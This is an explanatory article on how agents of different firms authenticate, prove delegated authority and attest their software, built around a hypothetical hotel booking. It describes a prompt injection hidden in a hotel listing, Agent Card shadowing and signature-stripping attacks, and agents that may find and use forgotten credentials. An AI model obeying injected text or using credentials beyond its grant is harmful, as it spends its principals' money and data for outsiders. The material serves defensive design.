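# Authentication and trust between AI agents of different parties, and why no complete framework exists

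## What must be settled before one party's agent can rely on another's?

An AI agent is software, driven by an AI model, that takes actions such as calling tools or messaging other software, with limited human supervision. Every agent has a principal, the person or organisation it acts for, and an operator, the party that runs it. The two can differ, as when a firm rents its purchasing agent from a software company that hosts the agent and uses another company's model. Agents now buy from, book with and negotiate with agents that belong to other people and firms, so each side needs grounds to rely on software it did not build and cannot inspect. Engineers have tools for parts of this problem, most of them older than AI agents, but no widely adopted framework combines them across organisations.

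Suppose firm A's purchasing agent asks firm B's travel agent, which is also software, to book a hotel in Lisbon by 18:00 for at most 900 euros. B's agent does not handle hotels, so it passes the booking to firm C's agent, which does. No firm controls the others' software. A2A Protocol's *A2A and MCP*, a documentation page for a messaging protocol between agents, includes a similar arrangement among its standard use cases, in which a travel-planning agent coordinates separate agents for flights, hotels and activities.

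### Five questions about one hotel room

Before B's agent acts on the request, somebody has to establish which agent is making it, whom that agent acts for, what it may do, whether it will behave, and how reliance ends if one of those answers changes. Combining these five questions into a single quantity called trust is a mistake, because a good answer to one can leave the next unanswered.

Authentication establishes which entity sent a request. For example, B's server might confirm that a message came from the agent that A registered as its purchasing agent. But that agent may serve forty employees and two subsidiaries, and the message comes from the same agent whether the finance director needs a room for work or a trainee wants one for a personal trip. If a software company runs the agent for many customers, the login may show only that one of those customers is behind the request.

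Even if B learns that the agent is acting for A's sales department, B still does not know what the department allowed. This is a question of authorization. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, distinguishes authentication, which establishes who an entity is, from authorization, which establishes what it may do. The agent wrote the figure of 900 euros in the message, and B cannot tell from the message whether anyone at A set it. The message may also omit other limits, such as whether the agent may accept a non-refundable rate or whether B may give the traveller's passport details to C. Even a clear limit can allow more than intended, since permission to make "a booking of up to 900 euros" covers ten such bookings unless someone keeps count. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) draws a similar distinction between identity binding, which establishes who acts on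 whose behalf, and delegation, which limits the authority that each agent receives.

The booking can still go wrong even when every permission is in order. Suppose one of the hotel listings that C's agent reads contains a line, invisible to human readers, with instructions for any AI system to choose this hotel and add the premium package. If the agent complies, it has fallen for prompt injection, meaning it obeyed text that it should have treated only as data. The 890-euro booking is under the limit and in the right name, but it is for a room nobody wanted. Security engineers have an older term, the confused deputy, for any program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone else's purpose. Enterprise Security Tech, in an account of official guidance on agents, describes a corporate version in which a compromised agent with excessive permissions approves payments or modifies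 contracts while the audit logs look normal.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of security in commerce between agents, likewise treat the integrity of the agent, the authorization of transactions and trust between agents as separate dimensions, because failures can spread from one layer to another. For each pair of layers in such a system, they asked whether a compromise in one could cause harm in the other without triggering the other's defences. They found twelve such routes, including one from an injected prompt to an unauthorized transfer. They mark three as more speculative than the rest because they lack direct evidence.

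The last thing to settle is how an agent's authority ends. At 15:00 firm A discovers that someone has tampered with its purchasing agent and wants every outstanding request void. A can switch off its own agent but not B's, and it may not know that C is involved, though C's agent is confirming a room at that moment. Revocation, the withdrawal of a credential or permission before it expires, works only if everyone still relying on it hears about the withdrawal. Even when the authority expires as planned at 18:00, that deadline binds C's agent only if B's agent passed it on.

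The same questions apply in the other direction, because A's agent is about to send a traveller's data, and perhaps money, to something that presents itself as B's agent. *AI Identity* describes a model called the Triangle of Trust, in which user and agent, agent and service, and user and service must each establish trust separately, so that an agent cannot get into a service just because the service trusts its user. The Lisbon booking involves more than three parties, and C, which makes the reservation, has no relationship with A.

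### Keys, certificates and tokens

Most methods for answering these questions start with a pair of keys. A program generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can give to anyone. To sign a message, the sender's software uses the message and the private key to compute another number, called the digital signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and nobody can feasibly produce a matching signature without the private key. If someone changes a figure in the message from 900 to 9,000 along the way, the check fails.

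A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular private key signed this exact message. It doesn't prove that the message is true or that anyone at A approved it. A copy of a signed request also remains valid, so a thief could send it again later. Careful designers therefore include the time and a number used only once in the signed text.

A public key is just a long string of digits, so B needs a way to know that a particular key belongs to A's agent. A certificate is a short file stating that a given public key belongs to a given name until a given date, and it is signed by an issuer, usually called a certificate authority. B checks the signature with the issuer's public key, which B must already have obtained in some way it trusts. B then has to know only a manageable number of issuers instead of every agent, but it must decide which issuers to believe, and about whom.

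*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposed architecture for agents that work across organisations, follows one request through these steps. Before any request, two organisations swap the public keys of their certificate authorities, and they share nothing else. When an agent of the first organisation needs something from the second, it signs the request with its private key and attaches its certificate. The receiving side then checks that

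- the first organisation's authority signed the certificate;
- this authority belongs to the federation (the group whose members accept one another's issuers) and is vouching for its own organisation;
- the certificate has not expired;
- the receiving organisation has not revoked the sending one.

The condition about vouching for one's own organisation matters because, without it, any member of the federation could issue a certificate for "firm A's purchasing agent". *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* also reports that the system it describes does less than the design. At the hop between two organisations, the system checks only for revocation, and the paper leaves sending the signature and certificate with every hop to a real deployment. Even the full set of checks would not cover the 900 euros. A separate policy component at the receiving organisation examines each action its tools take.

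Web services mostly use tokens to manage permissions. A token is a piece of data that a server issues, often after a login, and that a program attaches to its later requests. It may carry limits, such as "may read prices" or "may book". OAuth 2.0 is the common standard for issuing tokens that grant access, and OpenID Connect adds a standard way to convey who logged in. The ordinary kind is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo point out that bearer tokens and fixed API keys (long passwords for programs) do not prove identity, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. The holder of a sender-constrained token must also prove possession of a particular private key, so a thief who copies only the token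 cannot use it.

### A2A and MCP

The Lisbon booking could use two open protocols. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, lets one agent hand work to another. The receiving agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its skills, address and login requirements. Its publisher can now sign the card. The requesting agent reads the card, logs in and sends a task. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released, connects an agent to tools and data. A's agent would use A2A to reach B's, B's would use it to reach C's, and C's would use MCP to look up free rooms in a database.

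A2A and the Model Context Protocol are both now under the Agentic AI Foundation, and both are used outside research labs. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) claims the backing of more than 150 organisations, though that number is weak evidence of how much work passes between firms. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits, and says that implementers spend most of their integration time on authorization.

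A2A lets the parties choose how strong the login is. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) lists the methods a card may name: API key, HTTP authentication, OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect, or mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates. Anyone who has copied an API key can use it, which is not true of a certificate, so two agents can both conform to A2A and offer very different assurance about who is calling. The protocol also treats the other agent as opaque, so the requesting side cannot see its tools, memory, model or plan (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). This helps B keep its pricing logic private, but it gives A very little evidence for judging whether B's agent will behave.

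Adding C makes the login question harder. Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, asks whose token arrives when a request reaches the final system. The token that C's room database receives might represent C's agent, B's agent, A's agent, or the employee at A who wanted the room. That identity determines whose permissions apply and whose name goes in the log.

### Inside one firm and between three

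Inside a single firm, much of this is manageable because one administrator issues the identities, sets the permissions, reads all the logs and can switch everything off. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a system for running personal agents in which an agent's identity, within one deployment, is a name that the software matches against a local list. This is adequate when the same people control the list and the agents on it. The implicit trust between colleagues' software does not extend to another operator's agent, which needs a credential that the receiving system can verify.

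A set of systems that are under one administration and accept the same credential issuers is usually called a trust domain. The Lisbon booking crosses three trust domains. A's log shows a request to B, and C's log shows a booking from B, so anyone reconstructing what happened needs the cooperation of firms that may by then be in dispute. The role of "senior buyer" may have a precise meaning at A that C doesn't recognize. C also has no obligation to act when A revokes its agent's authority.

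*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), NIST's plan for a demonstration project, limits the first round to agents within enterprises, where control and visibility are greater. It leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. That choice may reflect the difficulty of the external case, but it is also a sensible way to scope a first project. Fisher and Galluzzo discuss external agents more directly in their post. They note that a firm has little or no control over the identity of a consumer's agent, and that if the consumer gave the agent a password, the firm may struggle to tell that it is not dealing with a human. This also limits the firm's ability to refuse agents, since it can turn away only those it recognises.

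Companies have accepted each other's logins for years. An employee signs in at company A, and company B accepts A's statement about who she is. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that this arrangement, known as federation, does not transfer to agents because it assumes a stable human identity, a login with a clear beginning and end, and a trust relationship that the firms set up beforehand. Agents create sub-agents on demand, acquire new capabilities mid-session, and produce chains of action across four or five trust boundaries, which no single organisation can assemble or verify.

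That is an argument about assumptions, not a measurement, and it is probably weaker for some cases than for others. If A, B and C all signed contracts and exchanged keys last year, federation could plausibly handle the login in the Lisbon case. But if B's agent found C's in a directory a minute ago, B and C have no prior relationship on which to base federation.

### What an AI agent changes

Booking software worked across companies long before it used language models, but its programmers decided in advance which calls it could make, and a reviewer could list them by reading the code. An agent receives an instruction in ordinary language and chooses its actions as it goes. It can run tools and, as *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes, find and interact with other agents at run time. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that agents may try several paths unpredictably, and may even find and use forgotten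 credentials. This makes permissions hard to write. The standard advice is least privilege, which means granting only the access a task requires. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to apply it when nobody can fully predict which actions the task will require.

Conventional software stores a hotel's description as a string of characters and does nothing else with it. A language model reads both the description and its own instructions as text, and can confuse them. So an agent that reads the open web or messages from another firm's agent gives outsiders some influence over what it does next, even though its credentials remain valid.

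One party may also run several agents at once, some of them only briefly. B's agent might start three helpers that each spend ninety seconds comparing prices. If they share their parent's key, C cannot tell them apart. If each gets its own, someone has to issue and retire credentials that quickly. According to NIST's post, not everyone who deploys short-lived agents realises that their credentials should be short-lived too. Agents may also act long after any human was involved, so there may be no one available to confirm a doubtful request.

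An operator can copy an agent, including its private key, in seconds. Both copies then produce valid signatures, and B sees one agent. The operator can also replace the underlying model while keeping the agent's name, address and certificate. Every cryptographic check at B still passes, although whatever B had learned about the agent's conduct came from a different model. A human employee's name, body and judgement stay together, but their equivalents in an agent can be separated, so "which agent is this?" might refer to a key, a running process, a model with its instructions, or the firm responsible for paying the bill.

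## How can an agent prove which agent it is?

Firm B's server has received the request for a Lisbon hotel, and the signature on it is valid. To judge whether the right agent sent it, B first has to decide what it is trying to identify. The people who write internet standards have not settled this either. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports on the November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. There, the group responsible for OAuth met with a group that works on identities for software and discussed OAuth's client identifiers. Flanagan notes that people have often been imprecise about whether such an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it.

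### What "which agent" can mean

In the Lisbon booking, "A's agent" could refer to any of these:

- the software, for example version 4 of a purchasing program that a vendor sells to a hundred firms;
- one running instance of that software, with its own memory of the conversation so far;
- the language model that the software calls;
- the operator, which is the vendor if the vendor hosts the program;
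- the principal, firm A.

What B needs to know about the agent depends on the situation. If researchers find a security flaw in the purchasing program, B wants to know which version is calling. If a booking goes wrong, B wants to know which instance made it. B sends the invoice to firm A regardless of which version or instance was running.

The instance is the hardest of these to define. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for identifying individual AI systems, ties an instance to one user and one context window (the text available to the model). An instance is then roughly one chat session, and a new one is created if the user asks for an answer to be regenerated. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) defines an instance as running software and a model, combined with their state, memory and history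 at a given time. Under this definition, a copied agent gets a new identity with a record of its parent, while a long-lived agent keeps its identity through restarts as long as its memory and "core attributes" persist. It is less clear whether an agent keeps its identity when its operator changes its model.

The choice of definition matters in practice when agents create sub-agents. Say B's agent creates a helper to compare prices, and the helper contacts C's agent. C might want to know which software the helper runs, which agent created it, or whether B takes responsibility for it. Flanagan, who raises the sub-agent case, adds that some of these questions aren't strictly about identity, and that not everyone in a transaction needs all the answers. In *A2A Trust*, an individual's proposal to the IETF, Trujillo (2026) argues that no current standard defines how C could verify that B's agent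 legitimately created the helper. Under his proposal, a certificate authority would sign a template for each kind of agent, and each new agent would carry a verifiable record of its descent from a template.

Chan and colleagues proposed that an AI system's ID should contain an identifier, a unique string for the instance, and attributes such as who deployed it, its safety certifications or its past incidents. A helper agent's ID could link to its creator's ID, so that an investigator could trace a helper's bad action back to the agent that created it. They argued that existing labels were too coarse. An API token identifies a user or device at one service and cannot be used to identify an agent at another, and any attacker can copy a name written in a request.

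They also list four conditions for B to rely on an ID. B must have received the ID as its author wrote it, without tampering; the claimed author must be the real author; the ID must belong to the instance presenting it; and B must trust the author. The third condition matters because an attacker could attach a genuine ID to his own instance, which they call instance spoofing. Cryptography can help with all of these except trust in the author, and current mechanisms differ most in how well they handle instance spoofing.

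### Signed Agent Cards

Before A's agent sends anything to B's, it reads B's Agent Card. If B has signed the card, A's agent can check it as follows:

1. It fetches the card, usually from a fixed path on B's domain.
2. It sets the signature aside and rewrites the rest in a canonical form. The card is a JSON file, a text format made of named fields, and two files with the same content can differ in spacing or in the order of the fields. One changed character would break a signature, so the signer and the checker both apply the same rules: they sort the fields, remove the spare spaces and drop certain default values.
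3. It obtains the signer's public key. The signature comes with the key's name and sometimes with an address from which to download the key.
4. It checks the signature against the canonical text.
5. It decides whether to trust whoever controls that key.

If two programs disagree about whether the canonical form drops an empty field, they will reject each other's genuine cards. Most of the security depends on the last step, because an attacker can write a false card, sign it with his own key and supply the address of that key, and the signature will still verify. Ghumare therefore tells developers to verify the signature and then decide separately whether they would delegate work to the organisation behind the key. The signing toolkit described in JACS's *A2A Quickstart* reports these two results separately, so it can report that a signature is correct and also that its policy rejects the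 signer.

Signing mainly defends against an attack called shadowing. *Safeguarding AI Agents*, by Fu, Chen and colleagues, describes an attacker who clones a legitimate agent's card and alters a few fields, such as the address and the skill descriptions, sometimes using a name that differs from the original by one letter. Ghumare describes the simplest version, in which the attacker changes only the address. A's agent might find such a card in an online catalogue, with B's name and list of skills, and send the traveller's passport details to the attacker's server. Encryption would not help, because the attacker can get a genuine certificate for their own domain.

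If B signed the original card, the altered copy fails the check. A thief could copy the signed card word for word, but that copy would send everyone to B. He could instead delete the signature from the altered card, which works on any client that accepts unsigned cards, or sign the altered card himself, which works on any client that accepts any key. According to *Card Signing*, the documentation of the agent-building framework AG2, signing and checking are both optional, but once a developer turns checking on, the client rejects every unsigned card, including cards from a catalogue or a local cache, so deleting the signature no longer works. To detect a card the thief signed himself, A must already have B's real key from a source it trusts. AG2's error message is the same for an altered card and a wrong key, so the person on call may not be able to tell an attack from a botched key change.

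A valid signature from a known key therefore establishes that B published this description, but not that the description is true. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) points out that a correctly signed card can still contain false claims about skills, or text written to manipulate the agent that reads it. The card also doesn't identify an instance, because it names a service at an address, and B may run one process or five hundred behind that address.

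The card helps A's agent recognise B's, but it doesn't help B recognise its caller. B has to do that through whichever login method the card specifies.

Few agents publish cards openly. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid Agent Cards. A smaller survey, reported in API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026), found cards from 65 organisations, only ten of which publish one that a client following the specification can read. Neither count would include cards that firms share privately with partners, so the counts may understate business between companies. Since signing is optional, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the assurance as a baseline that applies only where agents choose to sign.

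### Workload identity

B can learn more about its caller if A's own infrastructure vouches for the running program. *AI Identity* reports that standards bodies have mostly treated agents as workloads (engineers' term for running software) rather than as users. SPIFFE is the main standard for naming workloads, and SPIRE is its reference software.

SPIFFE lets a program get a credential without a stored password. Normally, a program needs a password to prove its identity before it can get a credential, and that password has to be stored somewhere it could be stolen. SPIRE, which implements SPIFFE, identifies the program by examining it from outside. According to *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), the platform observes properties that the program "cannot choose for itself".

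SPIRE runs a central server and a small helper program on each machine. (SPIRE calls the helper an "agent", but it is not an AI agent.) *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) describes two checks. The helper first proves to the server which machine it is on. Then, when A's purchasing agent starts and requests a credential, the helper queries the operating system or the container platform about that process. *AI Identity* lists the properties it can check: the user account that the process runs under, its service account, the fingerprint of its software image, and data about the cloud machine. An administrator at A has already registered which properties go with which name. SPIRE issues a certificate only if they match, so another process on the same machine can't get the purchasing agent's credential just by requesting it.

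The name consists of a trust domain and a path within it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a procurement agent with the domain "corp" and the path "agents/procurement". Its credential is valid for minutes, so a thief would have little time to use it. A's agent then uses the certificate to connect to B's server over mutual TLS.

For B to accept the certificate, the two trust domains must federate by exchanging their issuers' public keys. B's server then checks the certificate only against the keys of the trust domain that appears in the caller's name. Both firms must also update their copies of these keys when the issuers replace them.

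B then knows that a process that matched A's registration currently holds this private key. That is much stronger evidence than a name in a message, but it depends on A's machines and on the care of A's administrators. If A registered a careless rule that counts any program on a certain server as the purchasing agent, B would receive a certificate that looked exactly like one issued under a strict rule.

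The name also usually refers to a role. If A starts ten copies of the purchasing agent from the same image and under the same account, all ten match the same registration and can receive the same name. SPIFFE can handle individual sub-agents if each runs as a separate process with its own registration. But a sub-agent may be just a second conversation inside a program that is already running, in which case the operating system has no separate process to identify.

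This may explain a disagreement about short-lived agents. *AIP* (2026), which proposes its own identity protocol, argues that issuing certificates takes too long for agents that exist only briefly, and that SPIRE requires dedicated infrastructure. *Federating Trust Perimeters* says SPIRE was built for short-lived software and lets an engineer manage thousands of certificates with a few configuration files. Both can be right if *AIP* means helpers that exist for a few seconds and *Federating Trust Perimeters* means containers. *AIP* concedes that SPIFFE gives stronger guarantees than its own protocol for stable software inside a company's own cluster.

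AIP names Uber, Stripe and Netflix as users of SPIFFE, and *AI Identity* reports that the payments company Block runs it in production together with OAuth and the IETF's newer work. This is good evidence that large companies can operate these systems, but weaker evidence that the systems would work between agents of firms with no existing relationship. AIP also notes that nothing maps a SPIFFE certificate to an A2A Agent Card, so someone who holds both has no standard way to show that the two describe the same agent.

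A carelessly designed system can also lose the proof of identity after checking it. Suppose B's gateway checks the certificate, then passes the request to a program that reads the caller's name from a text field the caller filled in. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* warns that the agent then chooses its own identity. *aiAuthZ* (2026) notes that these credentials also attach an identity only to a workload, a session or a token, not to each message in which an agent calls a tool.

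The IETF group that met with the OAuth group in November works on Workload Identity in Multi System Environments, or WIMSE, which deals with software whose requests cross several systems. AIP reviewed the drafts in this area from early 2026. One binds an agent's identity and its owner's into a single credential, which would let B see both the purchasing agent and firm A. According to AIP, this works between two parties but not along a longer chain. Another draft, AIMS, combines WIMSE, SPIFFE and OAuth in one model, and its authorization section still read "TODO Security". These drafts may have changed since, but the November discussion suggests that even the basic question of what an identifier refers to was still unsettled.

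### Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials

Federation cannot help two agents whose firms have never exchanged keys, but they can use decentralised identifiers (DIDs). The holder of a DID creates it without a certificate authority, and anyone can use it to look up a short document containing the holder's public key. Depending on the type of DID, that document may be stored on a website or a shared ledger, or software may compute it from the identifier. To prove that it holds the DID, C's agent signs a fresh random number sent by B's agent.

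This proves very little on its own. Anyone can quickly create a thousand DIDs, so B knows only that it is dealing with whoever controls this key, and perhaps that the same party has contacted it before.

The useful information comes from verifiable credentials, which are statements about the holder of an identifier, signed by an issuer. For example, a hotel association might sign a statement that the holder of C's DID is an accredited booking agency until December. C's agent stores the credential and presents it to B's agent, which checks the association's signature and the expiry date, and verifies that the presenter controls the DID. B and C need no previous relationship as long as both have some connection to the association.

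DIDs use much the same cryptography as ordinary certificates. They mainly change who assigns the name and how many issuers can make statements about its holder. B still has to trust the issuer of each credential and whatever system it uses to look up C's key. If that system is C's website, someone who takes over the website can replace the key.

Huang and colleagues build an identity scheme on this basis. Each agent would have a DID and credentials describing its capabilities, origin, permitted behaviour and security. A sub-agent would get its own DID and a credential linking it to its parent, so C could distinguish B's three price-comparing helpers and still trace all of them to B's agent. Huang and colleagues consider adapting the existing login protocols insufficient. But their scheme needs issuers that B would trust to vouch for something as vague as an agent's "behavioral scope", and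 a signed statement about that is only as reliable as the issuer's inspection of the agent. A hotel association can check whether C is a licensed business, but it is much less clear who could check how C's agent will behave.

### Can B find out which model is running?

None of these three mechanisms would reveal a change of model. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) observes that an agent can present a valid DID and a correctly issued SPIFFE certificate while running a compromised model on a tampered machine. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes that SPIFFE names capture properties of the workload but none specific to agents, and suggests extending the names.

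The obvious remedy is attestation, which is signed evidence about what software is running and in what environment. SPIRE's checks are a limited form of attestation, in which A's infrastructure examines A's own process and B has to trust the result A reports. Evidence that A cannot forge has to come from a source A does not control. This source is usually a trusted execution environment, a hardware feature that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system.

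Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built such a system for agents. Their aim was to let an operator prove that it had really run a particular guardrail, a program that screens what an agent does or says. The procedure is as follows:

1. The protected environment loads a public program *f*, which contains the guardrail, and computes its measurement *m*. This is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
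2. The program receives an input *x*, runs the agent under the guardrail and produces a response *r*. It then computes a second fingerprint, *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*).
3. The hardware platform signs a document that contains *m* and *d*, using a key that the operator cannot reach.
4. The user checks the platform's signature, computes the expected *m* from the published code, and computes *d* from the messages actually sent and received.

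If everything matches, this exact program produced this response to this input. Jin and colleagues simulated attacks in which the operator altered the guardrail's code, the signed document or the response, and verification detected all of them. The protection made responses and guardrail checks 25 to 38 percent slower and required a machine that cost about 19 cents an hour instead of one cent.

But *m* covers only the program *f*, not the developer's agent and its instructions, which enter afterwards as a secret input. The model, GPT-5.1, ran on another company's servers. The public code fixes which service the program calls and can confirm that it reached the genuine one, but the user has to trust the company that runs the service about which model answered. So a valid proof from this system does not establish which model the agent uses or what its instructions are. This was a deliberate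 choice to protect the developer's privacy, and a different design could measure more.

Such a design would load the instructions before the measurement and run the model inside protected hardware as well. This is becoming feasible. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that NVIDIA's H100 chips extend the protection to the graphics processor, where large models run. B would then receive a fingerprint of the model and its instructions, but would need to know what value to expect. B can compute that value for an openly published model, while the developer of a proprietary model would have to publish it. If the instructions are secret, their fingerprint reveals only whether they have changed since last time. The survey notes more generally that attestation is only as useful as the receiving party's ability to interpret it.

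Even evidence showing only that nothing has changed since last time would be useful, because it would let B notice when an operator had swapped the model. But B would have to trust more parties. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the evidence depends on the quality of the protected hardware, an up-to-date list of approved software, and the hardware maker's signing system. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that the commercial products are essentially collaborations between hardware makers and cloud companies, so a customer may have to trust both.

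Even if all of this works, and B knows the exact model and every word of the agent's original instructions, the measurement describes the software only as it was when it started. Since then the agent has read messages and web pages, perhaps including a hotel listing with a hidden command, and none of that changes the fingerprint. B also cannot predict what the agent will do just by knowing what it is. *AI Identity* points out that the same prompt can lead to materially different actions on successive runs, which also means that B cannot recognise an agent by its behaviour. The content-safety guardrail that Jin and colleagues tested caught only 54 percent of the unsafe material, and they warn against presenting proof that it ran as proof of safety.

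*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) tries to get around this with AEGIS, a system for agents on high-performance computers. AEGIS attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job. That may be more valuable to know, but somebody has to observe the actions, which is far easier on one computing cluster than across three firms that keep their systems closed to each other.

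### Does a service need to know who is calling?

An identifier that makes an agent easier to recognize also makes its user easier to track. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline that sees only a visit to its website learns much less than the agent knows. If the agent shows the same identifier to the airline, a pharmacy and a recruitment site, they can combine their records and learn what the person did and why.

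Leaving out the person's name does little for privacy, because a public key or DID that an agent uses everywhere links its activities just as well as a name does. Chan and colleagues saw this problem in 2024 and suggested showing different parts of an ID to different parties, so that perhaps only government authorities could see who the user is. They also admitted that it is difficult to stop someone who has obtained a user's identity from passing it on.

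A service often needs to know a fact about its caller, not who the caller is. C may only need to know that the caller works for an accredited agency and can pay 900 euros. Flanagan writes that establishing an agent's authority to do something does not necessarily require knowing who granted it. Verifiable credentials suit this approach because some formats let the holder reveal one field and withhold the rest. Huang and colleagues also propose zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. An agent could use one to prove that its budget covers the room without disclosing the budget.

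Even if an agent hides some fields of its credential, services can track it by the signature if it presents the same signed credential to all of them. To prevent this, the agent would need either a new identifier and a new copy of the credential for each service, or a proof that looks different every time, and this adds work for the issuers.

Anonymity also makes it harder to hold anyone liable, and Flanagan acknowledges that liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents at all. If the Lisbon booking turns out to be fraudulent, C cannot sue "an accredited agency" without knowing which one it is. One compromise is an identifier that means nothing to C but that an investigator can trace. Some organisation then has to keep the list that connects identifiers to people, and everyone has to trust that organisation with it.

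The objection is weaker for business agents, because firm A's name will be on the invoice anyway. It applies more to A's employees. If each of the forty people who use the purchasing agent had a permanent identifier attached to every request, C could assemble a record of their trips that it does not need to sell them a room.

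## How can an agent prove on whose authority it acts?

Even if B's server has established that the Lisbon request came from firm A's purchasing agent, B still has no evidence that anyone at A agreed to spend 900 euros, because the agent wrote that figure itself. B needs a statement from someone entitled to spend A's money, and a way to check the request against that statement.

### Trust management

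Security researchers worked on this problem long before AI agents existed. Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy (1996), in *Decentralized Trust Management*, pointed out that a certificate identifies the holder of a key, but a program must also determine whether to trust that key for a particular purpose. The program had to look up the holder's name in a list of permitted actions, then check whether local policy allowed the request. Certificate systems left both steps to each application's programmers. Blaze and colleagues warned that a mistake in matching names to actions could be as dangerous as a mistake in matching keys to names.

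Their own system, PolicyMaker, attached permissions directly to keys. A program gave it the local policy, the credentials that came with a request, and a description of the proposed action. PolicyMaker returned yes, no, or extra restrictions that would make the action acceptable. In one example, a key can sign purchase orders for up to $500 alone, and for up to $5,000 if another authorized key countersigns. The seller doesn't need to know the keyholders' names or ranks.

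A policy could also let third parties grant permissions, within limits. PolicyMaker then approved an action only if it found a chain of authorizations from the local policy to the key that made the request, and the action met the conditions at every link. For the Lisbon booking, B's policy might accept orders of up to 5,000 euros that A's finance office has authorized. A credential from the finance office might let the purchasing agent's key order hotel rooms for up to 900 euros. An order for an 890-euro room meets both conditions, so B can accept it without knowing which employee wanted the room.

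But PolicyMaker did not interpret the descriptions of actions, so the applications that wrote and read them had to agree on what they meant. This is easy enough inside one bank, but A, B and C would have to agree on whether 900 euros includes the city tax and whether a serviced apartment counts as a hotel. Later standards have mostly dealt with how to carry permissions between systems, and left the meaning of each permission to the service that receives it.

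### Exchanging one token for another

The main standard for carrying authority from one web service to the next is RFC 8693, in which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describe how a program can trade a token it holds for one that it can use elsewhere. For A's purchasing agent, the exchange could go as follows:

1. An employee at A logs in, and the agent receives a token that represents her.
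2. The agent sends this token to an authorization server, which is a program that issues tokens. It can add a token that represents the agent itself, the name of the service it wants to call, and the permissions it wants there.
3. The server validates the tokens and applies its policy. The employee's token may include a field naming who can act for her, and the server can check the agent against it.
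4. The server issues a new token for the service that the agent named. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts one minute.

The server should also make the agent log in before the exchange. Otherwise, as Jones and colleagues note, anyone who stole the employee's token could trade it for other tokens.

If the agent sends only the employee's token, the new token identifies only her, and the service cannot distinguish the agent from the employee. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. Under delegation, the token identifies both, so the service can see that the agent is acting for her. The server decides which kind of token to issue. The difference matters in a dispute, because after impersonation the service's log records the booking as made by the employee herself.

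The token can also record a longer chain. If B's agent exchanges the token it received from A's agent for one that works at C, the new token might contain this:

```
subject:    employee at A
actor:      B's agent
              earlier actor: A's agent
audience:   C's booking service
expires:    17:40
```

This record is of limited use to C. Under the standard, C bases its decision on the main fields and the current actor, and treats earlier actors as "informational only". The actor entries contain identities but not permissions, so C can see that A's agent came before B's but not that A allowed 900 euros and B reduced this to 600. C has to trust that the server that issued the token applied those limits. The standard suggests restricting the new token's permissions but does not require the server to make them narrower than the old token's.

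The standard also does not tightly link the new token to the old one. If A cancels the employee's token, C's token may keep working until it expires, so withdrawing authority requires a separate mechanism.

Several 2026 proposals to the IETF address how to record the actors in a chain of delegation. *SPICE-ACTOR-CHAINS* (2026) notes that token exchange has no standard way to preserve and validate the delegation path across successive exchanges. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define six versions of such a record, including some that disclose the whole chain and others that disclose only part of it. Partial disclosure might suit B, which may not want C to learn who its customers are. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, adds that existing specifications lack a consistent way to represent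 delegation relationships across token types. All of these proposals are drafts, so C cannot assume today that B's software follows any of them.

### When two firms trust the same identity provider

Token exchange does not specify which server issues the token. C's booking service accepts tokens from C's own authorization server, which has no basis for trusting a token from A.

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) solves this for firms that already share a login arrangement. The grant, called ID-JAG, supports a pattern known as Cross-App Access. Suppose A's employees log in to both the purchasing agent and B's corporate travel site through one identity provider, the service that runs A's single sign-on. The agent sends the identity provider proof of the employee's login and asks for a grant addressed to B's authorization server. If policy allows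 the connection, the provider signs the grant, a short statement that identifies the employee, the agent (under the identifier that B uses for it) and B's server, and sets an expiry time. It can also list permissions. B's server checks the grant, finds the employee's account in its own records, and issues the agent an access token.

B therefore keeps control of its own tokens, and can grant less access than the statement specifies or refuse access entirely. A gains some oversight because every connection passes through the identity provider, whereas in an ordinary OAuth connection the two applications deal with each other directly, without going through the provider. The employee doesn't have to approve anything on B's site, but an administrator's policy then determines whether the agent gets access.

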